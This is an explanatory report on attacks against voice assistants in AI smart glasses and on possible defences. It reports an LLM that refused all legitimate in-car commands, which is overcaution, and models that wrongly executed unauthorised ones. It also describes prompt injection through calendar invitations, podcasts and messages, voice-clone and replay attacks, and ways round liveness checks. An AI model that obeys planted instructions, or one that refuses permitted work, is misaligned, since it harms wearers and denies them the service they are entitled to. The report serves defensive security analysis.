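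The calendar invitation attacks targeted Gemini on phones and the web, not on glasses. The Google and Samsung glasses also use Gemini and let the wearer check a calendar by voice, so the same kind of attack is worth testing there. A planted instruction may be harder to notice on glasses without a display. A phone user can look at the invitation and see its strange title, but a wearer hears only the assistant's summary, which may leave the strange part out.

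Incoming messages carry a similar risk, but only if their text reaches a language model. Meta's glasses could read a message aloud using a simple text-to-speech program, which can't follow instructions. But if the wearer asks for a summary of a group chat, a model has to process every message, including those from people the wearer doesn't know.

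## Can the glasses tell whether their wearer is speaking?

Saying "Hey Meta" to a stranger's glasses takes no preparation, unlike stealing a Bluetooth key or altering a podcast. The obvious defence is for the glasses to obey only their wearer, which requires two separate checks. **Liveness detection** determines whether speech comes from a live person wearing the device rather than from a loudspeaker or somebody nearby. **Speaker verification** determines whether that person's voice matches the owner's.

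Liveness detection has to reject a loudspeaker playing a recording of the owner, and speaker verification has to reject a thief wearing the glasses. A bystander talking from a metre away should fail both checks, and so should the chef whose amplified command activated the audience's glasses at Meta's Connect event. In the design by Xu and colleagues, the glasses check liveness, then verify the speaker, and carry out a command only if it passes both checks. If the command fails either check, the wearer can enter a password on the phone.

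Each check gives the speech a score and compares it with a threshold, as a wake-word detector does. The false acceptance rate is the share of illegitimate commands that pass, and the false rejection rate is the share of the wearer's own commands that fail. A stricter threshold lowers the false acceptance rate but raises the false rejection rate. Researchers often report the **equal error rate**, the error rate at the threshold where the two are equal.

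### What a pair of glasses can measure

The most familiar cue is the voiceprint. A neural network turns speech into a list of numbers that depends more on the speaker's voice than on the words. The owner enrols by saying a few phrases, and the device later compares the numbers from new speech with the stored ones. This needs only one ordinary microphone. Xu and colleagues got the clearest voiceprints from a microphone in the middle of the frame.

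Speech also makes the speaker's skull and skin vibrate, and glasses rest on both. The motion sensors in head-worn devices usually take fewer than 200 readings a second, too few to capture speech, which contains frequencies up to about 8,000 vibrations a second. Bone-conduction microphones can capture it, but they need steady contact with the skin. In a trial with three people, Xu and colleagues found that a sensor inside the arm of the glasses picked up a weak signal, along with noise that was probably from rubbing hair, so they put the sensors in the nose pads.

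The third cue is the sound field, or how loudness and arrival time vary around the frame. Suppose the wearer's mouth is 10 centimetres from the front microphone and 18 from one behind the ear. If we ignore the head in between, the wearer's voice is about 5 decibels quieter at the rear microphone and arrives 0.23 milliseconds later. For a bystander one metre in front, the distances are roughly 100 and 115 centimetres, so the loudness differs by only about 1 decibel and the delay is 0.44 milliseconds. The voice of a bystander to one side reaches one arm of the frame before the other, whereas the wearer's voice reaches both at nearly the same time.

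Some phone-based checks detect the puffs of air that accompany sounds such as "p". Xu and colleagues also tried this with sensors on the lower rim of the frame, but the sensors detected nothing usable.

### Recorded and cloned voices

A voiceprint check can't distinguish a person from a good recording of that person, because the recording contains the same voice. With a cloned voice, an attacker doesn't need a recording of the exact command. *When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough* (2025) describes clones made with Tacotron 2, a speech synthesiser from 2017, using as little as one sentence or as much as all of a participant's recordings. Every clone had a similarity score above 0.70 on a speaker verification model, but whether a product would accept a clone depends on the threshold that product sets.

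A maker can add a deepfake detector, which looks for traces that synthesis leaves in the sound. The best ones are very accurate in digital tests. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper about one such detector, cites a public leaderboard on which four commercial products had equal error rates between 0.38% and 0.79% on ASVspoof 5, a standard collection of genuine and fake speech. Averages like these can hide a weakness to one cloning method, which an attacker who can try several cloning tools could exploit. In *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025), a research system tested on the same collection had an equal error rate between 1% and 5% for seven cloning methods, but 22% to 24% for one that imitates a voice from a short sample.

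A voice clone aimed at someone's glasses normally has to be played through a loudspeaker, which makes it harder to detect. For *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025), researchers played genuine and fake speech aloud and recorded it again. Existing detectors then tended to classify the fakes as genuine, probably because the loudspeaker and room blur the traces that the detectors look for. In *ReplayFactor* (2026), He, Zhou and colleagues trained a detector to look for signs of replay as well. On a collection of replayed deepfakes, the equal error rate fell from 11.86% to 3.05%, which is still several times the rate that the commercial detectors achieved on a different collection without replay.

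Several microphones can help, because sound spreads differently from a loudspeaker than from a mouth. *Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection using Acoustic Maps* (2026) describes a detector that maps the directions from which sound energy arrives. It has only about 6,000 adjustable parameters, few enough that a wearable's chip could plausibly run it. But data is limited. According to *Acoustic Simulation Framework for Multi-channel Replay Speech Detection* (2025), only one public collection contains real replay recordings from four microphone arrays in four environments, and earlier studies found that unfamiliar environments, which smart glasses enter every day, were among the hardest problems.

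### Matching speech with vibration

Feng, Fawaz and Shin (2017) proposed a different approach, VAuth, in *Continuous Authentication for Voice Assistants*. It compares the sound picked up by the microphone with the vibrations of the wearer's body. They attached a small accelerometer (a sensor that measures movement) to glasses, earbuds and a necklace, and connected it by Bluetooth to a phone running Google's assistant.

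VAuth first discards any sound that arrives while the wearer's body isn't vibrating with speech. It then compares the remaining sound with the vibration in short segments, and discards any segment where the pitch differs by more than 25% or the two signals don't resemble each other. A classifier decides whether the remaining segments match the vibration well enough to pass to the assistant. The wearer doesn't have to enrol, because VAuth doesn't build a profile of anyone's voice.

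Eighteen people each spoke 30 commands with the sensor in each position, once standing still and once jogging. VAuth accepted more than 97% of the commands on average, and jogging didn't reduce accuracy. To measure false acceptances, the researchers paired the vibration from one command with the microphone recording of another, and VAuth accepted 0.09% of these mismatched pairs. Two people who spoke quietly had many more commands refused with the necklace. One Korean speaker also did badly with the glasses. Feng and colleagues blame a lack of nasal consonants in Korean, but Korean has several. With one speaker per language, the cause could equally have been that person's voice or the fit of the glasses.

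A mathematical argument in the paper explains why longer commands are safer. If a command contains n speech sounds, the probability that mismatched sound and vibration pass by chance is at most

e^(−2n(θ − μ)²)

where θ is the threshold and μ is the average similarity score of mismatched sounds. If θ exceeds μ by 0.3, the limit is about 17% for ten speech sounds but 0.5% for thirty. The true rate may be far below these limits, which assume that the scores are independent. Still, a one-word shortcut, such as those on the Oakley Meta Vanguard, gives a check of this kind very little to compare.

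An attacker could try to vibrate the accelerometer with loud sound. When white noise was aimed straight at it at 90 decibels, the accelerometer detected the sound only from within about 30 centimetres. At the two lower volumes tested, the limit was 5 centimetres. The researchers consider an attack from so close very unlikely. It is possible on a packed train, but the wearer would almost certainly notice a loudspeaker playing at that volume beside their face.

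VAuth accepts commands from whoever is wearing the sensor, as Feng and colleagues state, so a thief wearing the glasses would pass. They assume that owners won't share the sensor.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *WearID*, tried the same comparison with ordinary smartwatches and a Google Home speaker. A smartwatch's motion sensor took only 100 or 200 readings a second, so it couldn't record speech directly. But it lacked the filter that removes faster vibrations, and these appeared in its readings at a false, lower frequency:

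f_alias = |f − N × f_s|

Here f is the sound's frequency, f_s is the number of readings per second, and N is the whole number that brings the result into the sensor's range. At 200 readings a second, a 1,030-hertz tone appears at 30 hertz. WearID applies the same distortion to the microphone recording and then compares the result with the sensor's readings.

WearID accepted 99.8% of commands when ten people used it normally, holding the watch up to their mouths. It did less well when the attacker used the owner's voice. When set to let through 10% of impersonation and replay attacks, it accepted 91% to 93% of the owner's commands with the better-performing watch. The abstract's 97% detection rate for fake commands combines these attacks with easier cases, including ultrasound, which the watches' motion sensors didn't respond to at all from 25 centimetres.

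WearID's attack tests suit a smart speaker better than glasses. WearID assumes that the attacker speaks to the Google Home while the owner and the watch are elsewhere, so the two devices record different sounds. On glasses, the microphones and the vibration sensor sit in the same frame, so an attacker's sound reaches both. The check then depends on the vibration sensor picking up little or nothing through the air.

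### AuthGlass: comparing microphones around the frame

Xu and colleagues ran the most detailed test on a glasses frame, in a paper that adds more attacks and comparisons to their earlier work. Their prototype has 14 ordinary microphones and two bone-conduction ones. Forty-two people sat still in a quiet conference room and spoke 15 phrases, such as "take a photo" and "pay the bill". They said each phrase twice at each of three volumes, producing 3,780 genuine recordings.

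The researchers then played every recording in seven attack settings. In the first, a dummy head and torso wore the glasses and played the recordings through its mouth. In the other six, the dummy stayed silent while a good loudspeaker played them from one metre away in front, behind, left and right, and from 50 and 25 centimetres in front. All the sound travelled through air.

Their liveness detector, AuthG-Live, uses only the ordinary microphones. For each recording it lists how much later the sound reached each microphone than the central one, and how loud it was there by comparison. It then measures how closely the list of delays d and the list of loudness ratios e match the average lists D and E from genuine speech:

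accept if cos(d, D) > 0.9937 and cos(e, E) > 0.9822

The function cos equals 1 when two lists have exactly the same proportions. The detector uses the same average lists for everyone, so it recognises when speech comes from a wearer's position without identifying the wearer.

With all 14 microphones, accuracy was above 96% against the loudspeakers in every position, but only 76% against the dummy wearer. Each test used equal numbers of genuine and attack recordings, which makes 76% worse than it sounds. If the detector accepted 94% to 97% of genuine speech, it must have let through 42% to 45% of the dummy's commands. (The paper also describes its accuracy as one minus the equal error rate. On that reading, about 24% got through.)

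Xu and colleagues traced the problem to microphones that picked up sound with nearly the same delay and loudness wherever the source was. They tested smaller sets of microphones, and the best set of seven, placed asymmetrically, raised accuracy against the dummy above 96%. The best sets of four and five reached about 94%. All of the best sets included microphones behind the ear, far from the mouth.

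### Attacks that a detector hasn't met

The team also adapted seven earlier liveness detectors to their frame. Several were almost perfect when trained and tested on the same kind of attack, but all seven got worse when trained on one attack setting and tested on the others. The two that relied on the sound of the loudspeaker itself declined most, which suggests that they had learned to recognise particular equipment and that an attacker with a different loudspeaker might get past them.

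Comparing air and bone signals did not solve the problem either. One detector, BoneAuth, fell from around 90% accuracy to 75%. Another, Eve Said Yes, stayed around 50%, no better than guessing. Sound travelling through the air also shook the bone-conduction microphones, so a replayed command produced matching air and bone signals. VAuth's sensor barely responded to distant sound, so the choice and mounting of the sensor may matter as much as the comparison itself.

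AuthG-Live did best across all seven settings, and it needs no attack recordings for training. But the comparison favours it slightly because its best version uses the microphones that performed best against these same seven attacks, so the attacks weren't entirely new to it.

Its figures are probably optimistic, for two similar reasons. The researchers used all the genuine recordings to set each threshold so that 97% would pass, so the 97% was chosen, not measured on new people. They also picked the microphones by running the benchmark on every combination. If the set of seven includes the central microphone, there are 1,716 ways to choose the other six, and the best result among so many will be partly due to luck. A fair test would fix the thresholds and layout first, then record new people and new attacks.

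### Layouts like those of real products

Xu and colleagues also imitated two commercial products by using only the prototype microphones in positions similar to those on the products and reducing the audio to the 16,000 samples a second typical of such glasses. The table gives the liveness accuracy, where 50% is no better than guessing.

| Microphones used | Loudspeaker 50 cm to 1 m away | Loudspeaker 25 cm in front | Dummy wearing the glasses |
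|---|---|---|---|
| All 14, full sampling rate | Above 96% | Above 96% | 76% |
| Best seven, full sampling rate | Above 96% | Above 96% | Above 96% |
| Five, as on Ray-Ban Meta | Above 95% | High | About 50% |
| Four, as on Rokid | Above 96% | About 50% | About 50% |

The Rokid glasses have two microphones on each arm, arranged symmetrically. A loudspeaker close in front of the glasses sends nearly the same sound to both sides, as the wearer's mouth does, and the four microphones don't provide enough information to tell the two apart. The Ray-Ban Meta's fifth microphone, near the nose, provided enough information to detect the close loudspeaker but not the dummy.

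This shows that a maker could reject most ordinary bystanders using microphones like those already in its glasses, but would need a different microphone layout to stop a determined impersonator. It doesn't show that either product would fail, because the recordings came from the prototype and the work doesn't establish that either company uses such a detector. The dummy attack is hardly practical while somebody is wearing the glasses, but a thief could put stolen glasses on a model head and play the owner's voice through its mouth.

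The tests also don't cover a command that an attacker plays while the wearer is speaking, because nobody was talking during the replays. The researchers made no recordings in noise, and they list adaptive replay among the attacks they haven't tested. Nearly all of the 42 participants were students, and 37 spoke English with a Chinese accent.

### Recognising the owner

For speaker verification, Xu and colleagues trained a second network, AuthG-Net, on the voiceprint, bone vibration and sound field together. It identified the right person in about 98% of recordings, compared with 91% using only the central microphone. When they added bone-conduction microphones, accuracy was about 97% with every set of ordinary microphones they tested, so these sensors help to recognise the owner even though AuthG-Live doesn't need them. For the Rokid layout, accuracy was 97% with bone conduction and 94% without,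 and the Ray-Ban Meta layout gave similar results.

The network had to pick the speaker from a small group of enrolled people. Refusing a stranger is a related but different task, so the score doesn't show how often the network would accept a thief. The test also used only live speech. A thief who wears the glasses and plays the owner's cloned voice from a small loudspeaker beside their own mouth would challenge both checks at once. The closest test to this attack is the one with the dummy.

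### What the checks cost the wearer

AuthG-Live applies two thresholds, each of which rejects 3% of genuine speech. A wearer who gives 30 commands a day would have about one refused if both thresholds reject the same commands, and nearly two if they reject different ones. In the second case, adding speaker verification that accepts 97% of genuine speech would lower overall acceptance to about 91%, or two or three refusals a day, if its errors are independent. Noise, wind or a loose fit could add more. The wearer can repeat a refused command, but so can an attacker, and each attempt is another chance to get past the check.

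The software also adds a delay. In the paper's "live" study, which streamed recordings to a Raspberry Pi, a simplified version took about 1.5 seconds regardless of the command's length. That is tolerable for sending a message, but a wearer who says "take a photo" of something moving may miss it. Processing raised the computer's power use by an average of 2.72 watts, roughly double its idle level. A maker could reduce this with a specialised chip, though glasses have very small batteries.

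The study adds these measurements but no new evidence on security. It tested the simplified software on the same recordings as before, so nobody wore a working system, moved about or attacked it in real time. VAuth's 2017 prototype came closer to a working system. It blocked Google's assistant on a phone until the match was complete, with an average delay of 0.3 seconds, although a separate server did the processing.

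### Voice checks in products

Phones and smart speakers have offered voice recognition for years, but their makers have warned that it isn't fully secure. When people turned on Trusted Voice on Nexus phones, Google told them that it was less secure than a password and that someone with a similar voice might get through. Feng and colleagues found that an attacker could pass it within five attempts just by mimicking the owner, even when the two were of different genders. In 2020, Wang and colleagues noted a similar warning in Google Home's documentation and found that the device could keep listening for 30 seconds after the wake word.

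Meta AI still didn't check whether the wearer was speaking in 2025, so buyers and testers need to look at the current settings of each model. If glasses are said to respond only to their wearer, they may compare voiceprints, which a recording could fool, or use the microphones to locate the speaker, which wouldn't stop a thief who is wearing them. They may also check the voice only during the wake word, as Siri did in the DolphinAttack tests, so a bystander can add a command after the wearer says "Hey Meta". Testers can tell these checks apart by having another person speak while the wearer stays silent, then playing a recording of the wearer, and finally having the wearer say the wake word and the other person say the command.

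### Commands that pass every wearer check

Even a perfect check can only identify who is speaking into the microphones. It can't stop instructions planted in a podcast, message or calendar entry, or audio from a fake Bluetooth headset.

Live translation needs other people's speech, so glasses with a check like VAuth's would have to label sound that doesn't match the wearer's vibrations instead of deleting it. The model would then have to translate the labeled speech without following any commands in it.

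An attacker can also get the wearer to speak the command. A stranger might ask how to make a call with the glasses, and the wearer might demonstrate. In the calendar attacks on Gemini, the user triggered some of the planted instructions by saying "thanks". On glasses, that word would pass both checks.

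## How can the harm from a false command be limited?

If the earlier defences fail and Meta's glasses accept a bystander's "Hey Meta, send a message to Ana" as the wearer's, they still don't send anything immediately. According to Meta's *How to call and message on AI glasses*, the wearer confirms the contact, dictates the text, hears it read back and then says "Yes", "No" or "Cancel". A bystander needs only one command to take a photograph, but to send a message they have to get through several turns of conversation while the wearer can hear the assistant's half.

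### Which actions need protecting

An action needs more protection if a false command could do more harm or if the wearer couldn't undo it. The table ranks actions on that basis, from least to most serious. The last column is a suggestion, not a description of any product.

| Action | Can the wearer undo it? | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Music, volume, timers | Yes, at once | None |
| Reminders, lists, calendar entries | Yes, if they notice the change | Spoken notice and a log on the phone |
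| Photos and videos that stay on the wearer's devices | Mostly, by deleting them | Light and sound when the camera starts |
| Messages, calls, sharing pictures | No, once someone has received them | Tap or wristband gesture |
| Payments | Sometimes, through a refund | Tap or phone confirmation, plus a spending limit |
| Unlocking a home or car | They can lock it again, but someone may already have got in | Confirmation on an unlocked phone |

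An action can belong higher in the table depending on the context. During a video call, the wearer can turn on the glasses' camera by voice, so "camera on" sends live pictures to another person. Since May 2026, Meta has let wearers in the United States and Canada ask to hear their emails. Reading an email aloud changes nothing, but it would reveal the email to a thief wearing the glasses. Actions can also be combined, as when AudioHijack emailed a user's calendar to the attacker.

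### Checks before the action

Let a be the probability that the glasses accept a false command, and c the probability that an attacker who has got that far also passes the confirmation. The command then succeeds with probability

a × c

The microphones that pick up a false command also pick up a spoken "yes". If a bystander's voice was clear enough for the command, it will usually be clear enough for the "yes", so c is close to 1 unless the wearer hears the read-back and objects. If the glasses require a tap on the frame instead, c is close to 0 for the same bystander, because a voice can't produce a tap.

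The **read-back** is still useful because it tells the wearer what is about to happen, but a 15-word message takes six seconds to hear at 150 words a minute.

A **wristband gesture** has the same advantage as a tap. Meta says wearers of its Ray-Ban Display glasses, which have a screen in one lens, can already start the assistant by tapping thumb and index finger together twice while wearing the wristband. **Confirmation on an unlocked phone** protects against the most attackers, but the wearer has to take out the phone. Xu and colleagues note that high-risk operations may need such a fallback even if the glasses check the wearer's voice.

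The glasses can announce an action and wait a few seconds for the wearer to cancel it. This delay works for a message, but only if the wearer hears the announcement. A spending limit caps the loss from a false payment but doesn't prevent the payment.

The next table applies these checks to the four attackers from the background section. Its entries are inferred from how the checks work, not from test results.

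| Check | Bystander | Remote author of audio | Attacker in radio range | Thief wearing the glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-back and spoken "yes" | Can answer | Can record a "yes", but must guess the timing | Can hear the question and answer | Can answer |
| Tap on the frame | Stopped | Stopped | May be able to fake the signal | Can tap |
| Wristband gesture | Stopped | Stopped | Would have to fake the wristband's signal | Stopped, unless they also have the wristband |
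| Confirmation on an unlocked phone | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped, unless they can unlock the phone |
| Delay with cancellation | Succeeds if the wearer misses the alert | Succeeds if the wearer misses the alert | Succeeds if the alert goes only to the attacker | Succeeds unless the alert also reaches the owner's phone |
| Spending limit | Loss capped | Loss capped | Loss capped | Loss capped |

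Button presses reach the phone over Bluetooth, so the radio attacker may be able to fake a tap. The glasses could prevent this by signing taps as well as liveness results.

The Ray-Ban Display has an optional lock to protect against thieves. According to Meta, the wearer enters a six-digit passcode on the touchpad or with the wristband, or unlocks their phone, each time they put the glasses on or wake the display. The waiting times grow after five wrong attempts, and the glasses need a factory reset after the twelfth, so a thief gets 12 guesses at a million possible codes. The lock doesn't stop a bystander from giving commands once the wearer has unlocked the glasses, and Meta warns that using the lock may shorten battery life.

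In June 2024 Meta also added an optional setting, "Auto-lock contacts", that requires confirmation before the glasses call, message or share. The release note doesn't specify whether the wearer confirms by voice or by touch. Testers should check which, because a bystander could give a spoken confirmation.

Even when a command requires a tap to confirm, the user can approve the wrong action. If planted speech has changed the recipient and the language model writes the confirmation question, the question may name Ana while the message goes to someone else. Ordinary software should therefore build the question from the recipient and text in the actual tool call. It should also control when the question appears, because a model may produce one only some of the time, as Voxtral Mini did in the AudioHijack tests.

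### How payment by voice works

Alipay+, a payment network run by Ant International, offers a payment service for smart glasses called GlassPay. According to the Alipay+ documentation, the owner sets it up by linking a wallet through a phone app, passing an identity check and reading a text aloud with the glasses on, so that the system can store a voiceprint. The owner also sets a daily spending limit.

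The wearer starts a payment by voice, button or screen, and the glasses scan the shop's QR code. The wearer says the amount, unless the code already contains it, and then says "confirm". Alipay+ compares the wearer's voice with the stored voiceprint and completes the payment.

Authorisation at the moment of payment therefore depends mainly on sound. The documentation presents the voiceprint as protection against spoofing but doesn't mention a check that the speaker is live and wearing the glasses. A stranger using their own voice should be rejected, but a good clone of the owner's voice might pass, especially if the system compares only a short phrase.

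The QR code is another obstacle, because an attacker using a podcast can't put one in front of the wearer's camera. A nearby attacker, however, could hold up a code for their own account. Somebody could also stick a false code over a shop's real one, and the wearer would then authorise the wrong payment in their own voice.

Rokid's glasses follow a similar sequence in China. Wearers link their Alipay account in the Rokid app and turn on voice verification, according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Alipay enables in-store payment functionality across China for AR glasses*. In an example from Jin's *Rokid unveils world's first "look and pay" smart glasses* (2025), the wearer says "Rokid, pay 10 yuan" and then "Confirm payment", while the lens shows the details. The display helps because a bystander's voice can't change what the wearer reads on it, but the wearer still approves the payment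 by voice. Rokid has since added GlassPay, according to AAP's *Rokid and Ant International Announce Integration of Smart Glasses Payment Capability*.

Some glasses can check the wearer's iris instead. Techgoondu's *Smart glasses can now scan your iris to pay for things* (2025) describes GlassPay, which runs on Xiaomi and Meizu glasses. It compares more than 260 features of the iris and, according to the company, detects photos, videos and masks. An iris check should stop both a bystander and a thief. However, Xu and colleagues rate the energy use of iris recognition as high and note that ordinary smart glasses lack the hardware for it.

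India has chosen to limit how much smart glasses wearers can pay by voice. In October 2025, the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the country's UPI payment system, announced that wearers could make small payments by scanning a code and giving a voice command, with no phone or PIN (The Week, *Wearable smart glasses can now be used for making UPI payments*, 2025).

A daily spending limit protects the wearer less the longer they take to notice a loss. If an attacker can repeat the attack every day, a wearer who sets a limit of $50 and checks the account once a week could lose $350. An alert on the phone after every payment would help the wearer notice sooner.

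### Keeping outside content away from the tools

Having to tap to approve every message would be tiresome if the assistant often sends messages as part of longer tasks. Designers of AI agents have therefore looked for ways to stop outside content from triggering tool calls.

One way to limit the harm is the **dual-LLM pattern**, which Willison proposed and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) describes. Suppose the wearer says, "Summarise this talk and send it to Ben." A privileged model reads only that request and plans two steps, getting a summary and sending it to Ben. A quarantined model processes the talk and returns the summary, without access to tools. If the speaker has planted an instruction to message Ana, the quarantined model may follow it, but it can't send anything. The planted words can still distort the summary that Ben receives.

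A second method, **information-flow control**, labels each piece of data with its source and keeps the label as the data moves between steps. If the wearer asks the assistant to send the summary "to the address the speaker mentions", the address is labelled as coming from the talk. A rule can then block its use as a recipient or require the assistant to ask the wearer first. The labels can also protect private data. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes marking sensitive data when the agent reads it and blocking tool calls that would send it to an unauthorised destination.

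Neither method stops content that contains no command from influencing a decision. For example, a stranger can write an invitation that sounds urgent, and the assistant may recommend it when the wearer asks which of today's invitations matters most.

The simplest rule is to fix permissions before the model reads anything from outside. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proves a result about this rule. He compares a real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitoring software, but whose model never obeys outside content. The real agent is relatively secure if

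leaks of the real agent ⊆ leaks of the reference agent

which means that every leak it has is one the reference agent has too. Dongol proves that an agent meets this condition if the system withdraws the tools that an injection could use at the first untrusted input and never restores them. The proof, which he checked by computer, assumes that each injection makes a single tool call and that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. A plan that sends private data to the wrong person by design would still count as relatively secure.

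On smart glasses, the assistant would lose access to messaging as soon as it started processing a talk or an email. To message Ana, the wearer would have to make a new request, which the system would handle without the earlier content. In a Live AI session, the assistant may hear a stranger within seconds, so this rule could disable messaging for the whole session.

All these designs also require a label for the source of each sentence. An email arrives separately from the wearer's request, but the wearer's voice and a stranger's reach the same microphones on the glasses. The label would have to come from a liveness check, and the best one Xu and colleagues designed was only about 96% accurate in quiet conditions. When the check mistakes a bystander for the wearer, the permission rules treat the bystander's words as commands.

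*Voice Agents* (2026) points out that recognising the speaker correctly doesn't settle what that person is allowed to do. *μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents with several simulated users who had different permissions. The software that ran the tools checked permissions against whichever user the agent named, without verifying the voice, so an agent could reach the right result with a tool call that it attributed to the wrong person. The best system met every user's goals and respected every user's privacy limits in 65% of the sessions that involved tools.

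### Why the model shouldn't have the final say

In *From Intent to Action*, Afroze, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models decide whether to carry out a voice command in a car. They wrote 202 scenarios, each with a transcribed command, the speaker's role, whether the speaker was authenticated, the state of the car and the available tools. The model had to choose one of seven responses, including carrying out the command, refusing, asking for confirmation and leaving the action to the driver's manual controls.

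GPT-4o and two Gemini models matched the researchers' answer in 83% to 89% of scenarios. Each wrongly carried out two or three of the 161 commands that called for another response. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrongly carried out 22. The scenarios weren't a sample of daily use, so these figures don't predict how often a wearer would encounter such errors. The models were also given accurate information about the speaker, which glasses may not have.

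With only general safety instructions, the even smaller Llama 3.2 3B never wrongly carried out a command, but it refused all 41 legitimate ones. More detailed rules reduced those refusals to 17 but led to six wrong executions. Afroze and colleagues conclude that separate software must check permissions and the state of the car before any command runs.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes software of this kind. The software requires a signed token before it runs a high-risk tool, and each token expires and covers only certain actions. If the model calls the tool without a token, the software blocks the call. In a sandbox test of a version with single-use tokens, the software rejected all 452 attempts to immediately reuse a token. On glasses, a tap could create a token for one message to one contact, so an instruction planted later in the conversation couldn't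 reuse the wearer's approval.

### Hands-free use and blind wearers

There are two reasons to require confirmation only for commands in the lower rows of the first table. A wearer who has to take out a phone to confirm every message may as well type it, and frequent confirmations teach people to approve without listening. If five of a wearer's 30 daily commands send something or spend money, the wearer would tap five times a day. A tap may sometimes save time. Meta's "quick connect" lets wearers start a message or call by holding one finger on the touchpad, which Meta presents as quicker and more discreet.

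Hands-free control matters more for blind wearers. *WhatsAI* (2025) explains that aiming a phone's camera is hard for someone who can't see the viewfinder, but glasses let them aim by turning their head and speaking. They can also say "Hey Meta, call a volunteer with Be My Eyes" to start a video call with a sighted volunteer. If that call required finding and unlocking a phone, a blind person holding a cane at a crossing would be without help when they needed it.

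A tap suits many blind wearers better than phone confirmation, because they can find the frame by touch and need only one free hand. They couldn't use a confirmation that appears only on a display, so the glasses also need to speak the recipient and the amount.

Wearers with other disabilities need other checks. Those with limited hand movement may be unable to tap, and people with aphasia, a language impairment, found gestures a burden in design work cited by *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026). *From Seeing to Acting* (2026) recommends that users control the type, detail and pace of feedback. Wearers could also choose how to confirm commands when they set up the glasses on their phone. The glasses shouldn't let anyone change this setting by voice alone, because a bystander could then turn off the check before giving a false command.

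Someone who can use neither hand could name a few trusted contacts in advance, such as family members and Be My Eyes, and let the glasses call or message them after a spoken "yes". A false command could still start an unwanted call, but only to someone on the list. For payments, an iris check or a low daily limit would make a tap unnecessary.

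## Who tests these devices now, and what does the law require?

Hacking contests and bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws to the maker, have both covered smart glasses. But they mostly pay for breaking into a device's software, which a bystander doesn't do by saying "Hey Meta".

### The Pwn2Own contests

At Pwn2Own, researchers win cash for successfully attacking current products in front of judges. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme of the security company Trend Micro, runs the contest and reports the flaws to the manufacturers. For its October 2025 event in Cork, Ireland, which Meta co-sponsored, it added Ray-Ban Meta glasses and Meta's Quest 3 and 3S headsets to a wearables category. The organisers had "dabbled with wearable devices in the past" (Childs, 2025, *Pwn2Own Returns to Ireland with a One Million Dollar WhatsApp Target*).

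The Zero Day Initiative defined a win in this category as native code execution, which means running the attacker's own program on the device. The glasses had to be set up and running their default settings. The table lists the prizes.

| Way of attacking the Ray-Ban Meta glasses | No action by the wearer | One action by the wearer |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely | $150,000 | $100,000 |
| From nearby, by radio | $100,000 | $70,000 |
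| Through a malicious app on the paired phone, to get photos, videos or the live camera feed | $30,000 | Not offered |
| Taking full control of the glasses with them in hand, for example through a USB port | $30,000 | Not offered |

A bystander who got the glasses to message Ana would have won nothing, because the assistant would still have been running Meta's program rather than the attacker's. Nearby attacks also had to use radio, which ruled out loudspeakers. An altered recording might have qualified, but only if it made the glasses run the attacker's code, which AudioHijack's recordings don't do.

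Other categories had similar limits. Contestants could attack an Amazon Echo Show, a Google Nest Audio or an Apple HomePod, but only over the network after taking over a router. The rules for phones excluded fake biometric data, such as masks and fingerprints, so a cloned voice would probably not have counted there either.

Nobody tried to hack the glasses at the Pwn2Own Ireland 2025 contest. *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025* (Childs, 2025) gives the full schedule, which has one wearables entry, a $30,000 attempt to take full control of a Quest 3S headset. The attempt failed on the last day because the team made the headset malfunction but didn't get its own code to run, according to Childs. Across all categories, the contest paid $1,024,750 for 73 previously unknown flaws.

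The lack of entries is weak evidence about how secure the glasses are. Eight entries targeted the same Canon printer, for a top prize of $20,000, so contestants may have preferred familiar products that were easier to break. Some may also have looked for a flaw in the glasses and found none, but the contest doesn't record unsuccessful searches.

The 2026 contest, held in Cork that October, did not include the glasses. The organisers had dropped most consumer devices, as Childs (2026) explained in *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*. The Zero Day Initiative instead offered $20,000 each for hacks of three health products: the Oura Ring 5, a Dexcom glucose sensor and a Garmin blood pressure monitor. One team broke into the Garmin monitor on the first day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One* (2026). The event paid out $1,262,000 for 98 flaws.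 Heute's *Hacker knacken Handys und kassieren 1,2 Millionen* lists wearables among the targets, but this can only mean the health products.

The 2026 contest also included AI agents that write software, and its rules for them help show how the security industry treats prompt injection. Contestants could plant hostile content in a web page or a media file, as a podcaster might, but they had to use it to exploit a flaw in the agent's software and run code outside its permitted limits. Prompts that merely coerce a model into malicious actions were out of scope, so a planted sentence that made an assistant send a message would not count as a hack under these rules.

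### What bug bounties pay for

Meta accepts reports about the Ray-Ban Meta's hardware, firmware, software and companion app. The scope page still calls the app by its former name, Meta View, and doesn't mention the Oakley models or the Ray-Ban Display. Meta advises researchers to ask before testing anything whose status is unclear.

Meta's bug bounty program has covered its smart glasses for years. Its *Announcing bug bounty updates for Reality Labs* (2021), published when the glasses were called Ray-Ban Stories, listed rewards for hardware flaws. The example it gave was $5,000 for gaining unauthorised access to a Quest headset's microphone. Meta also took the Ray-Ban Meta to a hardware-security conference in 2024, according to its *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025).

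Under these terms, Meta may not pay for a report that the glasses obey a stranger's voice. Meta rejects reports of missing features, and in 2025 Meta AI had no feature that checked who was speaking. Meta also excludes social engineering, such as tricking the wearer into speaking the command. A researcher would have a stronger case after bypassing a protection that Meta does offer, such as the passcode on the Ray-Ban Display or the setting that requires confirmation before a call. The scope page doesn't mention inaudible commands. They exploit the device's microphone, which is in scope, but Meta decides whether a flaw is risky enough for a reward.

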